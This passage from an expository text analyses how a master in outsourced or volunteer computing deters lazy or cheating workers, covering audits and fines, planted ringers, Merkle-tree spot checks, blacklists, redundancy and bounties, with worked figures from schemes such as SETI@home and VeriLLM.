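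High fines also keep workers out. In the system that Belenkiy and colleagues describe, the master gives a worker a task only if the worker has enough credit to pay the fine. If the fine is nine times the reward, a newcomer would need credit worth nine rewards before starting its first task. The master can lower this barrier only by auditing more, so it must choose between doing more work itself and attracting fewer workers.

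The rule guarantees only a minimum accuracy. The master picks a target, say 90 percent, and substitutes it for *q* in the formula. If it audits half of all results, *P* is 0.05 and the fine has to be 19 times the reward. Any method that is right less than 90 percent of the time then loses money. But a rational worker will use whichever method reaches 90 percent with the least work, so the master should expect about one wrong answer in ten if such a shortcut exists. Raising the target to 99 percent at the same audit rate raises the fine to 199 times the reward.

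### Do volunteers need auditing?

Fernández Anta and colleagues treat a project like SETI@home as a special case in which *c* is zero, since volunteers donate time that their computers would otherwise spend idle. Volunteers still value the credit, so *r* is positive. The threshold *c*/(*r* + *f*) is therefore zero, and any positive audit rate is enough to deter cheating. According to their Theorem 2, the master can give each task to a single volunteer, audit an arbitrarily small share of the results and still receive only correct answers. If it also awards credit only for results that pass an audit, it keeps almost all of the benefit *B*.

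The theorem follows from the assumptions, but *c*, the cost of computing a task, is not really zero. Volunteers pay for electricity, and a computer can finish only so many tasks a day. Khouzani, Pham and Cid note in *Incentive Engineering for Outsourced Computation in the Face of Collusion* that a lazy worker can earn more by taking on more tasks than it could compute honestly. For a volunteer who wants a high rank, *c* is mainly the credit they could have earned by faking other tasks in the same time.

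Suppose a result is worth one credit and a cheater can fake *k* results in the time an honest volunteer needs to compute one. If the project gives credit for every result that it does not find to be wrong, each fake earns 1 − *p*(1 + *f*) on average, with the fine also measured in credits. Faking is no better than computing if *k* times this amount is at most 1, so the project needs

*p* ≥ (1 − 1/*k*) / (1 + *f*).

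At SETI@home, a worker who could complete two or three honest workunits a day could perhaps have faked twenty, so *k* would have been about eight. Without a fine, the project would have had to audit 87.5 percent of results to remove the advantage of faking. With a fine of nine credits, auditing about 9 percent would have been enough. As *k* grows very large, the required audit rate approaches 1/(1 + *f*), the same as the fine-to-reward ratio of Belenkiy and colleagues.

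Awarding credit only after a passed audit makes Theorem 2 much more robust, because a faked result then never earns anything and sending more of them does not help. But honest volunteers rarely earn anything either. If SETI@home had audited one workunit in a thousand, an honest volunteer would have waited more than a year, on average, for each award. The project could have compensated by giving a thousand credits at a time, but a leaderboard that changes once a year would probably interest people much less than one that changes daily. The audits would also have occupied about 250 PCs all year.

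Theorem 2 also does not apply to projects that send each task to several volunteers and credit only those who gave the majority answer. In that arrangement, according to the 2015 paper by Fernández Anta, Georgiou and colleagues, *p* must exceed *r*/(*f* + 2*r*), which is one half if there is no fine.

### Gamblers and uncollectable fines

The thresholds above apply to a risk-neutral worker, who sees no difference between a certain gain of 6 and a gamble that gains 6 on average. Most people are risk-averse about their income and would prefer the certain 6. At an audit rate of 10 percent, they would therefore prefer honest work to cheating, which occasionally loses 30. Pham and colleagues prove that a contract that keeps a risk-neutral worker honest also works for a risk-averse one.

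They advise against lowering the fine to take advantage of this caution, because the master does not know how cautious each worker is, and a bolder one would start to cheat. Although they call risk neutrality the worst case, a worker who enjoys gambling is worse and might cheat even when the audit rate is above the threshold. A master can allow for a few such workers by auditing somewhat more often than the formula requires.

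Risk aversion causes more trouble when the master pays only for audited results, because even honest workers may not be paid. In the example, a worker spends 4 on every task and has a 40 percent chance of receiving 10. A cautious worker would want a higher reward to accept this. The risk matters less to someone who does many tasks, since over 100 tasks the worker would expect 40 payments, give or take about five.

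In theory, a master could deter cheating with hardly any audits by threatening an enormous fine. If it audited one result in ten thousand, a fine of 39,990 would deter cheating on a task that costs the worker 4. Khouzani and colleagues argue that nobody would take such a threat seriously, because the worker may not have the money and liability law may not allow the fine. They therefore cap the fine at *F*, the most the master can collect, such as the worker's deposit. If *F* is zero, the master can punish a cheater only by refusing to pay.

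A rational worker considers only the fine the master can collect. If the contract specifies a fine of 30 but the worker has just 5 to lose, the master needs to audit 4/15 of results, or about 27 percent, instead of 10 percent. If the master sets its audit rate by the fine in the contract, workers with empty accounts will cheat.

To deter cheating, the master needs *r* + *f* to be at least *c* divided by its audit rate, and its computing power limits that rate. If *c* is 4 and the master can audit at most 5 percent of results, the reward and fine must total at least 80. A master that can pay no more than 10 per task would then have to collect fines of at least 70. If it can't, no contract will stop some workers from cheating.

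The cap also affects whether outsourcing is worthwhile. Suppose an audit means redoing the task, which costs the master *v*, and the master pays the same for audited and unaudited results. Without a fine, the cost per task is *r* + *vc*/*r*. A higher reward reduces the number of audits needed, and the total cost is lowest when the reward is the square root of *vc*, which makes the total twice that amount. This is less than *v* only when *v* is more than four times *c*. In the example, outsourcing loses money if the master could do the task itself for less than 16. With a collectable fine of 30, outsourcing is worthwhile once the master's own cost exceeds about 4.5.

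### Workers who cheat again after a fine

The formula covers a single task, but many workers do thousands for the same master. The number of tasks makes no difference if the reward, the fine and the audit rate stay the same, because a worker who gains nothing by cheating once gains nothing by cheating repeatedly. It matters if each fine reduces the next one.

Shang and colleagues found that fines shrink with repeated cheating in the AI networks they studied, where a provider puts up a deposit and loses a fixed percentage of what remains each time an audit catches it. Suppose the deposit is 100, the percentage is 30, the network pays on delivery, the audit rate is 14 percent and cheating saves 4 per task. The first fine would be 30, so the expected fine is 4.2 per task and cheating does not pay. After one fine the deposit is 70 and the next fine would be only 21. The expected fine drops to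 2.9, and cheating pays on every task from then on. A worker who expects to stay for more than a few tasks will accept the first fine in order to profit from later cheating.

Shang and colleagues calculated how much a provider could gain this way in three networks, EigenAI, VeriLLM and Sertn AVS. All three pass the test for a single task. Over many tasks, a provider who always cheats would earn between 1.5 and 8 percent more than an honest one. These figures come from a model using the networks' parameters and do not show that any provider has cheated.

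A network needs larger deposits to deter cheating when its providers are likely to stay longer. With an audit rate of 1 percent and fines of 20 percent of the deposit, Shang and colleagues find that a provider with a 95 percent chance of staying for another day must post a deposit about 4 percent larger than the single-task formula requires. Their formula gives a deposit 20 percent larger than the single-task one at a 99 percent chance, and three times as large at 99.9 percent.

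A network can avoid the problem by taking the whole deposit the first time it catches a provider cheating. Belenkiy and colleagues' rule should also work, because the fine never shrinks and a worker who can no longer cover it receives no more tasks.

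## How can the master check work without redoing all of it?

With the same amount of computation, the master can run many more audits if each one checks only a small part of the task instead of all of it. The worker must not be able to tell in advance which part will be checked, or it would compute only that part.

### Planted keys

Golle and Mironov (2001), in *Uncheatable Distributed Computations*, designed several such checks for exhaustive searches. Suppose the master has a message and its encrypted version and wants the key. It gives each worker a block of 2³⁰ keys, about a billion, and the worker encrypts the message under each one to see whether the result matches the encrypted version. The problem, as before, is that a worker can report finding nothing without searching.

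Distributed.net gave prize money to the volunteer whose computer found the key. Volunteers had to search to have any chance of winning, but even an honest one would almost certainly never win. Magic numbers, the weaker of Golle and Mironov's schemes, replace the single prize with many small ones. The master pays for every key whose ciphertext has some rare feature, such as ending in twenty zero bits. A block contains about 1,024 such keys, and a worker can find them only by trying keys. The master confirms each find with one encryption. A worker who searches half the block finds about half of these keys and is paid accordingly, so claiming to have done more gains nothing.

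Pay then depends partly on luck. With 1,024 finds per block, it varies by only about 3 percent, but if the feature were so rare that a block held one find on average, 37 percent of honest workers would earn nothing. Workers paid for magic numbers can also stop before finishing a block. The master pays them fairly for the part they searched, but the real key may be in the rest.

The master can check a key search by planting ringers, which are keys it already knows the worker should report. For each worker, the master picks *n* keys at random from the worker's block and encrypts the message under each. It mixes the resulting ciphertexts with the one it wants to break and sends the worker the whole list. The worker must report every key that produces a ciphertext on the list, and the master pays only if the report includes all *n* ringers. Preparing ten ringers takes ten encryptions, while the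 search takes a billion. The worker can't tell the real key from a ringer, so if it withheld the real key it would risk withholding a ringer and losing its pay.

A worker who decides beforehand to search only a share *u* of the block finds all *n* ringers with probability *u*ⁿ, which is 35 percent for ten ringers and 90 percent of the block. If the worker is paid *r* for finding them all and a full search costs *c*, its expected payoff is *ru*ⁿ − *cu*. This is never more than *u*(*r* − *c*), so if the job is worth taking at all, the worker does best by planning to search everything, even without a fine.

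### Why workers stop at the last ringer

A worker that knows how many ringers there are doesn't have to decide beforehand how much to search, though. It can stop once it has found all *n* and still be paid. If the ringers are scattered uniformly over the block, the worker finds the last one after searching, on average, a share *n*/(*n* + 1) of the block, which is 91 percent for ten ringers. Golle and Mironov give the guarantee as 1 − 1/*n*, or 90 percent. If every worker stopped this way with ten ringers per block, the search would miss the real key about one time in eleven. Reducing the unsearched share to a thousandth would take about a thousand ringers per block.

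A remedy that takes less work is to hide the number of ringers. In the bogus-ringer scheme, the master plants 2*n* ciphertexts on the list, but only some come from keys in the worker's block. The master can make the rest, the bogus ringers, by encrypting the message under keys from outside the block, so no search of the block will match them. The number of real ringers is *n* with probability 1/2, *n* + 1 with probability 1/4, and so on up to 2*n*.

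When *n* = 10 and a worker has found ten ringers after searching a share *x* of the block, the chance that no more remain is very nearly ((1 + *x*)/2)¹¹. At *x* = 0.9 this is 57 percent, so stopping would save a tenth of the computation but carry a 43 percent risk of losing the whole reward. At *x* = 0.99, stopping would save a hundredth of the computation for a 5.4 percent risk. However close the worker gets to the end, the risk is several times the share of computation saved.

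Only a worker who has found all 2*n* ringers can safely stop. For *n* = 10, that happens once in 1,024 blocks, and the worker then skips about 1/21 of the block. Golle and Mironov prove that in this case at least about 0.99985 of the work gets done, compared with 0.9 for ten basic ringers. The master has to do ten more encryptions than with the basic ringers.

Magic ringers combine ringers with magic numbers by hiding the planted keys among many keys that match by chance. For example, the master could publish only the last twenty bits of each ciphertext on its list and ask for every key that matches. About 1,024 keys in the block match each entry by accident, and the worker can't tell which match the master planted, so it doesn't know when it has found the last ringer and could stop. A worker who quits after a share *x* of the block has found all ten planted keys with probability *x*¹⁰, and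 the risk of having missed one always exceeds the share of the work saved. The worker's report is longer, with about 11,000 keys for ten ringers and the real target, and the master has to test the thousand or so that match the real target.

SETI@home already sent each workunit to several volunteers, so it had less need for planted items. Anderson, who in 2001 was also chief technical officer of the commercial firm United Devices, told Zandonella (2001) of *New Scientist* that the scheme could be useful to companies that could not duplicate work in this way.

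### Ringers for routes and simulations

A ringer must be a result that a worker would report anyway. In key search the master can make ringers easily, by choosing a key and computing its ciphertext. A master looking for the shortest route through fifty cities can't make them this way, because it would need to know a very short route already, and finding one is the workers' job. In *Hardening Functions for Large-Scale Distributed Computations*, Szajda, Lawson and Owen get their ringers from the workers instead. The master first sends out a small share of the tasks, each to two workers chosen at random, and compares the answers. It then plants the best routes from these tasks in the remaining ones.

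The first wave can be small. If the master gives out 2 percent of the tasks twice, it is practically certain to obtain at least 100 of the 10,000 best routes, and for fifty cities those are all better than the 99.99999th percentile. This adds about 2 percent to the computing. The main drawback is that the second wave cannot start until the first has finished, so a job takes at least twice as long, although a master with several jobs can overlap them.

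Szajda and colleagues recommend asking workers for every route shorter than a cutoff, which keeps the ringers hidden and guarantees that they qualify. The master has to tune the cutoff, or it will receive far more routes than it wants. If it instead asked for any route whose length is on a given list, the list would identify the ringers. If it asked for the ten best routes, a task with many good routes might push the ringers out of the top ten, and an honest worker would appear to have cheated.

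Monte Carlo simulations, which estimate a quantity by repeating a random experiment many times, are easier to protect. A computer's random numbers are determined by a starting number called the seed, so anyone who reruns the program with the same seed should get the same answer. The master runs the simulation for one seed itself and sends the worker that seed mixed in with others. The worker returns an estimate for each seed, and the master compares the estimate for the seed it ran with its own result. A worker who runs only 19 of 20 seeds has a 5 percent chance of skipping the one the master checks, so it saves 5 percent of the cost *c* and loses 5 percent of the reward *r* on average. Skipping therefore lowers the worker's expected profit as long as *r* exceeds *c*.

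In the scheme Szajda and colleagues describe, however, the master uses the same secret seed in all the remaining tasks, so a worker who takes two tasks could look for the seed that appears in both. A careful master would prepare several secret seeds and avoid giving a worker the same one twice.

### Test tasks and blacklists

A master can also plant whole tasks whose answers it already knows or will check. Sarmenta's *Studying Sabotage-Tolerance Mechanisms through Web-based Parallel Parametric Analysis and Monte Carlo Simulation* analyses this method, which it calls spot-checking. Each task a worker receives is a planted one with probability *p*. If the worker gets it wrong, the master blacklists the worker, discards everything that worker has returned in the current batch and has others redo it. With *p* at 10 percent, the master issues 1/(1 − *p*) ≈ 1.11 tasks for every one it needs.

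Sarmenta was thinking of malicious workers, whom he called saboteurs. Suppose a share *g* of the workers are saboteurs, each handles *t* tasks in a batch, and each gives a wrong answer with probability *s* every time. A saboteur gets through one task uncaught with probability 1 − *ps* and through the batch with probability (1 − *ps*)ᵗ. Only the survivors' results count, so the share of accepted results that are wrong is

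*sg*(1 − *ps*)ᵗ / [(1 − *g*) + *g*(1 − *ps*)ᵗ].

Dropping the last term of the denominator makes the fraction slightly larger, which leaves a simple upper bound of *g*/(1 − *g*) times *s*(1 − *ps*)ᵗ. A saboteur that always cheats is soon caught, and one that hardly ever cheats does little harm. The product is largest at *s* = 1/(*p*(*t* + 1)), provided that this is below 1, and at that rate the share of wrong results is less than

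*g* / (1 − *g*) × 1 / (*pte*),

where *e* is about 2.718.

If one worker in five is a saboteur, each worker has 50 tasks, and the master checks 10 percent of the work, saboteurs do best by falsifying about 20 percent of their answers. The share of accepted results that are wrong is then about 1.7 percent, just under the bound of 1.8 percent. It would be 20 percent if saboteurs always cheated and nobody checked. If they always cheated with the checks in place, it would be only about 0.13 percent.

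The number of falsified answers, 1/*p*, stays at ten however long the batch is. A saboteur can therefore expect to slip about 1/(*pe*), or 3.7, wrong answers past the master whether the batch has 50 tasks or 500. This makes checking at the same rate much more effective in longer batches, and with 500 tasks per worker the error rate falls to about 0.18 percent.

They also deter rational workers, even without a fine, if the master holds back all pay until the end of the batch. In the usual example, with *r* = 10, *c* = 4 and no fine, a master that pays task by task has to audit 40 percent of results. If it holds back pay, it can test only 10 percent and pay nothing to a worker it catches. A worker starting a batch of seven tasks can save 4 by faking the first one, but it then has a 10 percent chance of losing 46, which is the 70 in pay minus the 24 it would spend computing the other six. That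 is an expected loss of 4.6, and it grows with each task completed, so the worker computes every task. With six tasks, the expected loss from faking the first one would be exactly 4, and the worker would be indifferent.

All of this depends on the blacklist. If saboteurs can return under new names, Sarmenta's bound becomes roughly *g*/(*pl*), where *l* is the number of tasks a saboteur does before it leaves. The bound is 4 percent for saboteurs who stay for 50 tasks, and the checks have little effect on one who leaves after every task.

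### Committing to every output before the questions

Ringers and test tasks need an answer prepared in advance. The master can instead wait until the worker has finished and recompute a random sample of its work. Du, Jia and colleagues (2004) describe the general problem in *Uncheatable grid computing*. A worker has to compute *f*(*x*) for every *x* in a set but return only the interesting values, and the master wants to know whether it went through the whole set. Here *f* is the function being computed, not the fine.

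*Uncheatable Grid Computing and Its Application in Drug Discovery*, by Murugesan and Du, describes a customer who pays $200 to have two molecules matched in 100 million configurations and receives the best hundred. The customer could ask for the scores of a few random configurations, but a lazy worker would compute only those scores after being asked. Asking for all the scores up front would prevent this but require a very large transfer, which Murugesan and Du put at 20 gigabytes for 10 billion scores.

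One solution uses a cryptographic hash function, which turns data of any length into a short string, and nobody can feasibly find two inputs that give the same string. The worker hashes its scores in neighbouring pairs, then hashes those hashes in pairs, and continues until a single string, the root, is left. This structure is called a Merkle tree. Once the worker has sent the root, it cannot change any score without changing the root.

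The master chooses its samples only after the worker has committed to its scores. In Murugesan and Du's small example, the master asks about the second of eight scores. The worker returns that score, 8, its neighbour, 3, and two hashes from elsewhere in the tree, D and B. The master hashes 3 and 8 together to get C, hashes C with D to get A, and hashes A with B. If the result equals the root, 8 is the score the worker committed to. The master then computes the second configuration itself to see whether 8 is right.

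Each sample needs one hash per level of the tree, and doubling the number of scores adds one level. With 1,000 samples from the 10 billion scores, the worker sends 0.53 megabytes instead of 20 gigabytes, and the master recomputes one score in ten million.

If the worker has computed a share *u* of the outputs and guesses each of the others correctly with probability *q*, it survives *m* samples with probability

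(*u* + (1 − *u*)*q*)ᵐ.

A worker who skipped half the work and cannot guess has less than one chance in 10,000 of passing a check of 14 samples. If each output is a yes or a no and a guess is right half the time, the master needs 33 samples for the same assurance. As with ringers, the worker does best by either computing everything or guessing everything. If each guess is right with probability *q*, guessing everything passes a check of *m* samples with probability *q*ᵐ. Honest work is therefore more profitable whenever the cost of computing everything, *c*, is less than *r*(1 − *q*ᵐ), where *r* is the payment.

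Batching can make spot checks work even for the coin-checking job. If the worker commits to answers for a million coins, of which 99 percent are valid, and the bank then rechecks 1,000 at random, a lazy worker who always answers "valid" escapes detection about four times in 100,000.

Sampling is much weaker against a worker who falsifies very little. A saboteur in the drug search could do all the matching, find the best configuration and report a poor score for it. Checking a thousand random scores out of 10 billion would have a one in ten million chance of catching the false one. A rational worker has no reason to do this unless somebody pays for it, since one false score saves no computation.

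### When the samples are drawn

The TIG Foundation's network, which pays participants called benchmarkers to solve computational problems, samples their solutions and requires a Merkle proof for each sampled one. TIG Foundation's *Probabilistic Verification* describes a benchmarker that doubles its claimed output by adding one fake solution for every real one. Three samples catch this 87.5 percent of the time. If pay is proportional to the number of solutions, three samples make any amount of padding unprofitable, because a benchmarker whose real solutions make up a share *u* of its claim multiplies its pay by 1/*u* but keeps it only with probability *u*³.

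The worker must commit to its outputs before it learns which ones will be checked, and this order is easy to get wrong when the worker and the master don't communicate directly. In the non-interactive version of Du and colleagues' method, the worker derives the samples from its own root. A dishonest worker can then keep changing one fake output and recomputing the root until the samples include only genuine outputs. If half its outputs are fake and there are ten samples, this takes about a thousand attempts of a few dozen hashes each. With 100 samples it would take about 10³⁰ attempts.

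In *VeriLLM* (2025), a design for checking AI language models that run on strangers' machines, each machine posts the root of a Merkle tree over its model's internal values. Once all the roots are public, a hash of the whole set determines which positions to check, so a machine that posts early cannot predict them. The last machine to post, however, already knows the other roots and could try different versions of its own to get favorable positions. A network that uses this rule must therefore also keep the roots hidden until everyone has committed, or take enough samples that trying different roots has almost no chance of working.

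### Hashing the intermediate steps

Some tasks produce a single answer that is easy to guess, so the master has no set of results to sample. Belenkiy and colleagues make guessing harder by also requiring evidence of the computation. The master breaks the program into small steps, and the worker records each step's inputs and outputs. The worker then hashes the whole record into one short string, 160 bits in their example, and returns it with the result. The master audits by running the same program and comparing the strings. David Molnar had already suggested requiring SETI@home's volunteers to return a hash of this kind, but Belenkiy and colleagues worked out how it interacts with fines.

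The method assumes that a worker who does, say, 30 percent of the normal computing can produce the correct record at most about 30 percent of the time. This means the worker can do no better than computing three tasks in ten properly and inventing the rest. Belenkiy and colleagues call this the unique inner state assumption. Given this, they prove that a worker earns less by cheating if the fine is at least 1/*p* times the reward and the reward covers the cost of the work.

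In the coin example, 99 percent of coins are valid. If the bank checks one answer in ten and the worker returns only "valid" or "invalid", the bank catches a lazy worker once in a thousand coins. The fine then has to be 999 times the reward to make guessing unprofitable for every worker. With the hash, a fine of ten times the reward is enough, and the bank doesn't need to audit more often or know what the work costs each worker.

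An honest worker can fail the check. A worker who runs a faster program that reaches the right answer by different steps will return a different hash. SETI@home's staff might have welcomed that, since they could not vouch for the patched clients, but the project would also have given up the faster versions it later adopted. The hash also changes if two processors round a single digit differently, so the method suits programs that give identical results on every machine. If the program uses random numbers, the master has to supply the seed.

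An audit under this scheme still repeats the whole task, so the hash reduces *q* but not *v*, whereas a Merkle tree reduces *v*. The two can be combined, because a worker can put its intermediate states in a tree and let the master recompute a few steps between them. Szajda and colleagues describe a similar earlier method by Monrose, Wyckoff and Rubin, in which the worker's program saves its state at intervals and a verifier reruns part of the computation. This works well against lazy workers, since one who skips half the steps gets half the record wrong. But a saboteur can spoil the final answer by corrupting a single step, which a small sample will usually miss.

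### Tests that the worker recognises

Ringers and test tasks fail as checks if the worker can tell them from real work. Szajda and colleagues illustrate the problem with two versions of a search for a key to DES, an old encryption standard. In one, the master has the message and its ciphertext, and planting a ringer takes a single encryption. In the other, the master has only the ciphertext, and workers look for any key that turns it into plausible text. To plant a ringer, the master would have to find another key that produces plausible text, which may take more computation than giving every task to two workers.

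Ordinary English text stored as ASCII has a zero bit at the start of every byte. For a 64-character message, a wrong key produces all 64 of these zeros with probability 1/2⁶⁴. DES has only 2⁵⁶ keys, so most likely no wrong key would pass even this one test.

Declaring an arbitrary result interesting does not help the master hide its tests. Szajda and colleagues imagine a master that plants routes of length 100 and tells workers to report any route of exactly that length. A worker that understands the problem and has already found many shorter routes will realise that these are tests. It can report them and withhold the better routes.

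Workers may also recognise test tasks that repeat. A master that knows few answers has to reuse them, and a worker that keeps a record of its past tasks will notice the repeats. If saboteurs recognise nine tests in ten and always answer those correctly, a check rate of 10 percent works like one of 1 percent. In the earlier population of 50 tasks each and one saboteur in five, saboteurs now do best to falsify every task they do not recognise as a test, and about 13 percent of accepted results are wrong instead of 1.7 percent. The master would see workers pass most of its tests and might well conclude that they were honest.

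The master can instead draw the tests from ordinary tasks and recompute them afterwards to get the answers. Tests are then indistinguishable from real work, but each one takes the master as much computation as an audit.

### Tasks with too few parts, or parts in a fixed order

*Pipelined Algorithms to Detect Cheating in Long-Term Grid Computations* (2009) divides earlier defences into replication, which multiplies the amount of computing, and special-purpose solutions. Ringers and sampling do depend heavily on the structure of the task. Checking 33 samples takes negligible work when a task produces 10 billion scores, but it means redoing a third of a task that has only 100 outputs. In a search for large primes, a task may consist of testing a single number, so checking any sample means redoing the entire task.

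That test, which GIMPS uses, is also sequential. It starts from one number and repeatedly applies the same operation to the previous result. The master can't hide a ringer in the work because all the values form a single chain. The docking program AutoDock has a milder form of the same problem, since it changes a molecule's position at random, step by step. Murugesan and Du adapted their sampling to it, and for about 100 million energy calculations the worker sent 4 megabytes instead of 4.8 gigabytes.

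For fully sequential tasks, Szajda and colleagues propose duplicating only part of the work. The master might give four tasks to five workers and divide each task into segments. In every segment, two workers do the same piece of work and the other three work alone, and no worker knows whether another has the same piece. After each segment, the workers return their latest values. The master compares the two that should match, then shuffles the values so that each worker continues from a point that another may have reached.

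A worker in this group who fakes one segment faces a 40 percent chance that another worker has computed the same segment. A worker who fakes all of five segments escapes detection only 8 percent of the time. The master never has to compute anything itself, and the scheme adds 25 percent to the computing. With ten segments, faking one saves a tenth of the work but carries a 40 percent chance of detection, which is a poor trade for a rational worker. But the workers must stay synchronized, which is difficult when people switch their computers off at night. An undetected fake also does more damage than in an ordinary task, because the next worker computes honestly from a false starting value.

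## Does giving the same task to several workers keep them honest?

Redundancy means giving the same task to several workers and comparing their answers, so the master can check a result without doing the task itself. This works well when a few workers return wrong answers independently. It is less reliable when the workers are rational, because they may all do best by returning the same easy answer.

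### How often the majority is wrong

Suppose each worker independently returns a wrong answer with probability *w*, and all wrong answers are identical. This is the worst case for the master, and it is realistic in key search, where every lazy worker reports "nothing here". If the master sends out two copies and accepts only matching answers, the share of accepted answers that are wrong is

*w*² / (*w*² + (1 − *w*)²).

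Suppose each worker independently returns the same wrong answer with probability *w*. If a client sends out three copies of a task and uses majority voting, the result is wrong with probability 3*w*² − 2*w*³.

| Each worker is wrong | Two copies that match | Majority of three |
|---|---|---|
| 1% of the time | 0.01% | 0.03% |
| 5% of the time | 0.28% | 0.73% |
| 20% of the time | 5.9% | 10.4% |

Requiring two matching copies lets through fewer wrong answers than taking a majority of three, because the master discards every disagreement and sends the task out again. When each worker is wrong 20 percent of the time, about a third of pairs disagree, and the master uses an average of 2.9 copies per accepted answer. The master can use fewer copies by sending a third only after a disagreement. The error rate is then the same as for a majority of three, but at *w* = 5 percent the master needs only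 2.1 copies on average.

Adding voters helps only if workers are usually right. Fernández Anta and colleagues prove that adding two voters never increases the error rate if each worker cheats at most half the time. If workers cheat more often than that, voting increases the error rate. For example, when each worker is wrong 60 percent of the time, a majority of three is wrong 65 percent of the time.

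Voting takes much more computation than planted tests. In the earlier example with one saboteur in five, Sarmenta's spot checks and blacklist reduced wrong results to 1.7 percent while adding 11 percent to the work. Majority voting would need eleven copies of each task to do as well against saboteurs who always cheat. *An Authentication Protocol in Web-computing* (Wong, 2006) explains that majority voting is less efficient because it doesn't use the information a vote on one task gives about the workers to judge their other tasks.

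Wong's alternative still uses two copies of each task. He arranges the workers in a line and gives each one two tasks, one shared with each neighbour. The master accepts a worker's results only if both match. If a fifth of the workers always return the same wrong answers, a bad worker passes only when both its neighbours are also bad, so about 1.5 percent of the workers who pass are bad. But 36 percent of the honest workers fail because they are next to a bad one.

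All these figures improve greatly if wrong answers rarely match. The SETI@home client returned its best candidates even for an empty patch of sky, so two volunteers who each made up a list of detections would almost never make up the same one.

Comparing workers' answers works only if honest answers match. Wong describes a protein-folding program that gave noticeably different results under Linux and Windows, and on Intel and AMD processors. The remedy he reports is to send copies of a task only to computers with the same hardware and software.

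Even two copies of each task double the computing, and a master who pays its workers also doubles its wage bill, from 10 to 20 per task in the running example. BOINC projects can reduce the extra computing by duplicating fewer tasks for computers with good records.

### When everyone returns the easy answer

A rational worker considers what the other workers will do, rather than cheating at the fixed rate assumed so far. Suppose the master gives a task to two workers who cannot communicate. If their answers match, it pays both. If they differ, it recomputes the task, pays whoever was right and fines whoever was wrong. Belenkiy and colleagues give one worker's payoffs, shown here with *r* = 10, *c* = 4, *f* = 30 and *q* close to zero. Cheating means returning an easy answer that any lazy worker would choose, and it costs nothing.

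| | The other worker computes | The other worker cheats |
|---|---|---|
| **Compute** | *r* − *c* = 6 | *r* − *c* = 6 |
| **Cheat** | *rq* − *f*(1 − *q*) = −30 | *r* = 10 |

Computing is better by 36 if the other worker computes, but cheating is better by 4 if the other worker cheats, because the answers then match and the master doesn't check them. It is therefore a Nash equilibrium for both workers to compute and another for both to cheat, and they earn more when both cheat.

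This resembles the game between Ana and Ben, because each worker's best choice is to do the same as the other. Belenkiy and colleagues compare it to a repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which workers would go on cheating until somebody computed honestly, but in a prisoner's dilemma each player has one best choice whatever the other does. The master can at least make it harder for workers to settle into cheating by drawing a new random group for each task, as Belenkiy and colleagues propose, so that nobody learns what a regular partner does.

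A worker who is unsure about its partner will compute if it thinks the partner will compute with a probability of at least *c*/(*r* + *f*). This is the same threshold as for audits, because a partner who computes exposes a cheat as surely as an audit does. With a fine of 30, the threshold is 10 percent, so a small amount of honesty among the workers is enough to make the rest honest.

### A few workers who are always honest

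Belenkiy and colleagues first get rid of the cheating equilibrium by assuming that a share *h* of the workers always compute. If the master gives a task to *m* workers chosen at random, a cheat escapes only when none of the other *m* − 1 is one of these honest workers. The chance of catching it is therefore at least

1 − (1 − *h*)ᵐ⁻¹.

With two workers, a cheat's chance of being caught is *h*, the share of workers who are always honest. If one worker in ten is always honest, a cheat faces the same risk as under a 10 percent audit rate. Once the rational workers respond by doing the computation, all the answers agree and the master has nothing to recheck.

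A master who does not know the workers' costs again needs a larger fine. If one worker in twenty is honest and the master sends out two copies of each task, the fine has to be 19 times the reward. A third copy nearly doubles the chance of catching a cheat, to 9.75 percent, and lowers the required fine to about nine times the reward. But the master then pays a third reward on every task, so a master who can collect the larger fine would do better to stay with two copies.

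*h* is hard to know, though. Deterrence depends on each worker's own estimate of how many others are honest, so the figures Belenkiy and colleagues give hold only if the master's estimate is no higher than the workers'. If workers all believe that everyone else cheats, the presence of a few honest workers they don't know about won't deter them until the fines start. The master could raise *h* by running some of the workers itself, but those machines would in effect be doing audits.

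A hybrid strategy adds random audits of tasks on which all the workers agree. If the master audits these with probability *p*, it catches a cheat with probability

1 − (1 − *p*)(1 − *h*)ᵐ⁻¹.

If each task goes to two workers and one worker in twenty is honest, auditing 5.3 percent of matching pairs raises a cheat's chance of being caught to 10 percent. Belenkiy and colleagues print a different formula, 1 − (1 − *p*)(*h*ᵐ + (1 − *h*)ᵐ), which gives the probability that the master checks a randomly chosen task. In the same example without audits, their formula gives 9.5 percent, but a cheat's chance of being caught is 5 percent. A master who relied on their formula would set the fine at about half the necessary level.

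If no worker is certain to be honest, *h* is zero and the chance of catching a cheat is just *p*. Even with two workers per task, the master must then audit 10 percent of tasks to rule out the equilibrium in which everyone cheats, the same share as with one worker.

### A bounty for exposing a cheat

The master can also remove the cheating equilibrium without any reliably honest workers, by paying a bounty *b* to whoever gives the right answer when the answers differ. A worker who computes while its partner cheats then expects *r* − *c* + *b*(1 − *q*) instead of *r* − *c*. This beats cheating as well if

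*b*(1 − *q*) > *c*.

In the example, any bounty above 4 is enough. Belenkiy and colleagues set it to at least *r*/(1 − *q*), which is 10 here, so that it works even if the master does not know *c*. With a bounty of 10, a worker whose partner cheats earns 16 by computing and 10 by cheating. Computing is the better choice whatever the partner does, so the only equilibrium is for both to compute. The answers then always agree, so the master never pays the bounty.

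The workers must still believe that the master would pay the bounty. A master that cannot recompute a task cannot tell which of two different answers is right, so its promise is not credible unless someone else can settle the dispute. *Betrayal, Distrust, and Rationality* (2017), which studies a client who uses smart contracts to hire two cloud providers, assumes a trusted third party for this. The client asks the third party to recompute the task only when clear evidence shows that this is necessary.

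According to Belenkiy and colleagues' Theorem 6, a master with two workers needs only this bounty and a fine greater than zero. The bounty does its part, but the claim about the fine is true only for answers that are hard to guess. A worker whose partner computes will also compute only if *r* − *c* is at least *rq* − *f*(1 − *q*), which means

(*r* + *f*)(1 − *q*) ≥ *c*.

If the easy method also costs something, *c* is the cost it saves. When *q* is close to zero, the condition reduces to *r* + *f* ≥ *c*. Any reward that makes the job worth taking satisfies it, even without a fine. The table covers more predictable answers, with *r* = 10 and *c* = 4.

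| Chance that a lazy guess is right | Smallest fine that works |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0 |
| 50% | 0 |
| 70% | 3.33 |
| 90% | 30 |
| 99% | 390 |

With a fine of 1 and *q* = 0.9, for example, a cheat whose partner computes expects to earn 8.9, while honest work earns 6. The proof mistakenly uses the reward in place of the guesser's cost, so the condition it derives for the fine is necessary for honesty but not sufficient. Belenkiy and colleagues do tell the master to push *q* close to zero by asking for a hash of the intermediate steps, and with the hash their theorem holds. In the coin-checking job without the hash, answering "valid" without checking would still be more profitable than honest work if the master used two workers and a token fine. Their rule would also require a bounty of at least 1,000.

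### Why paying only the majority backfires

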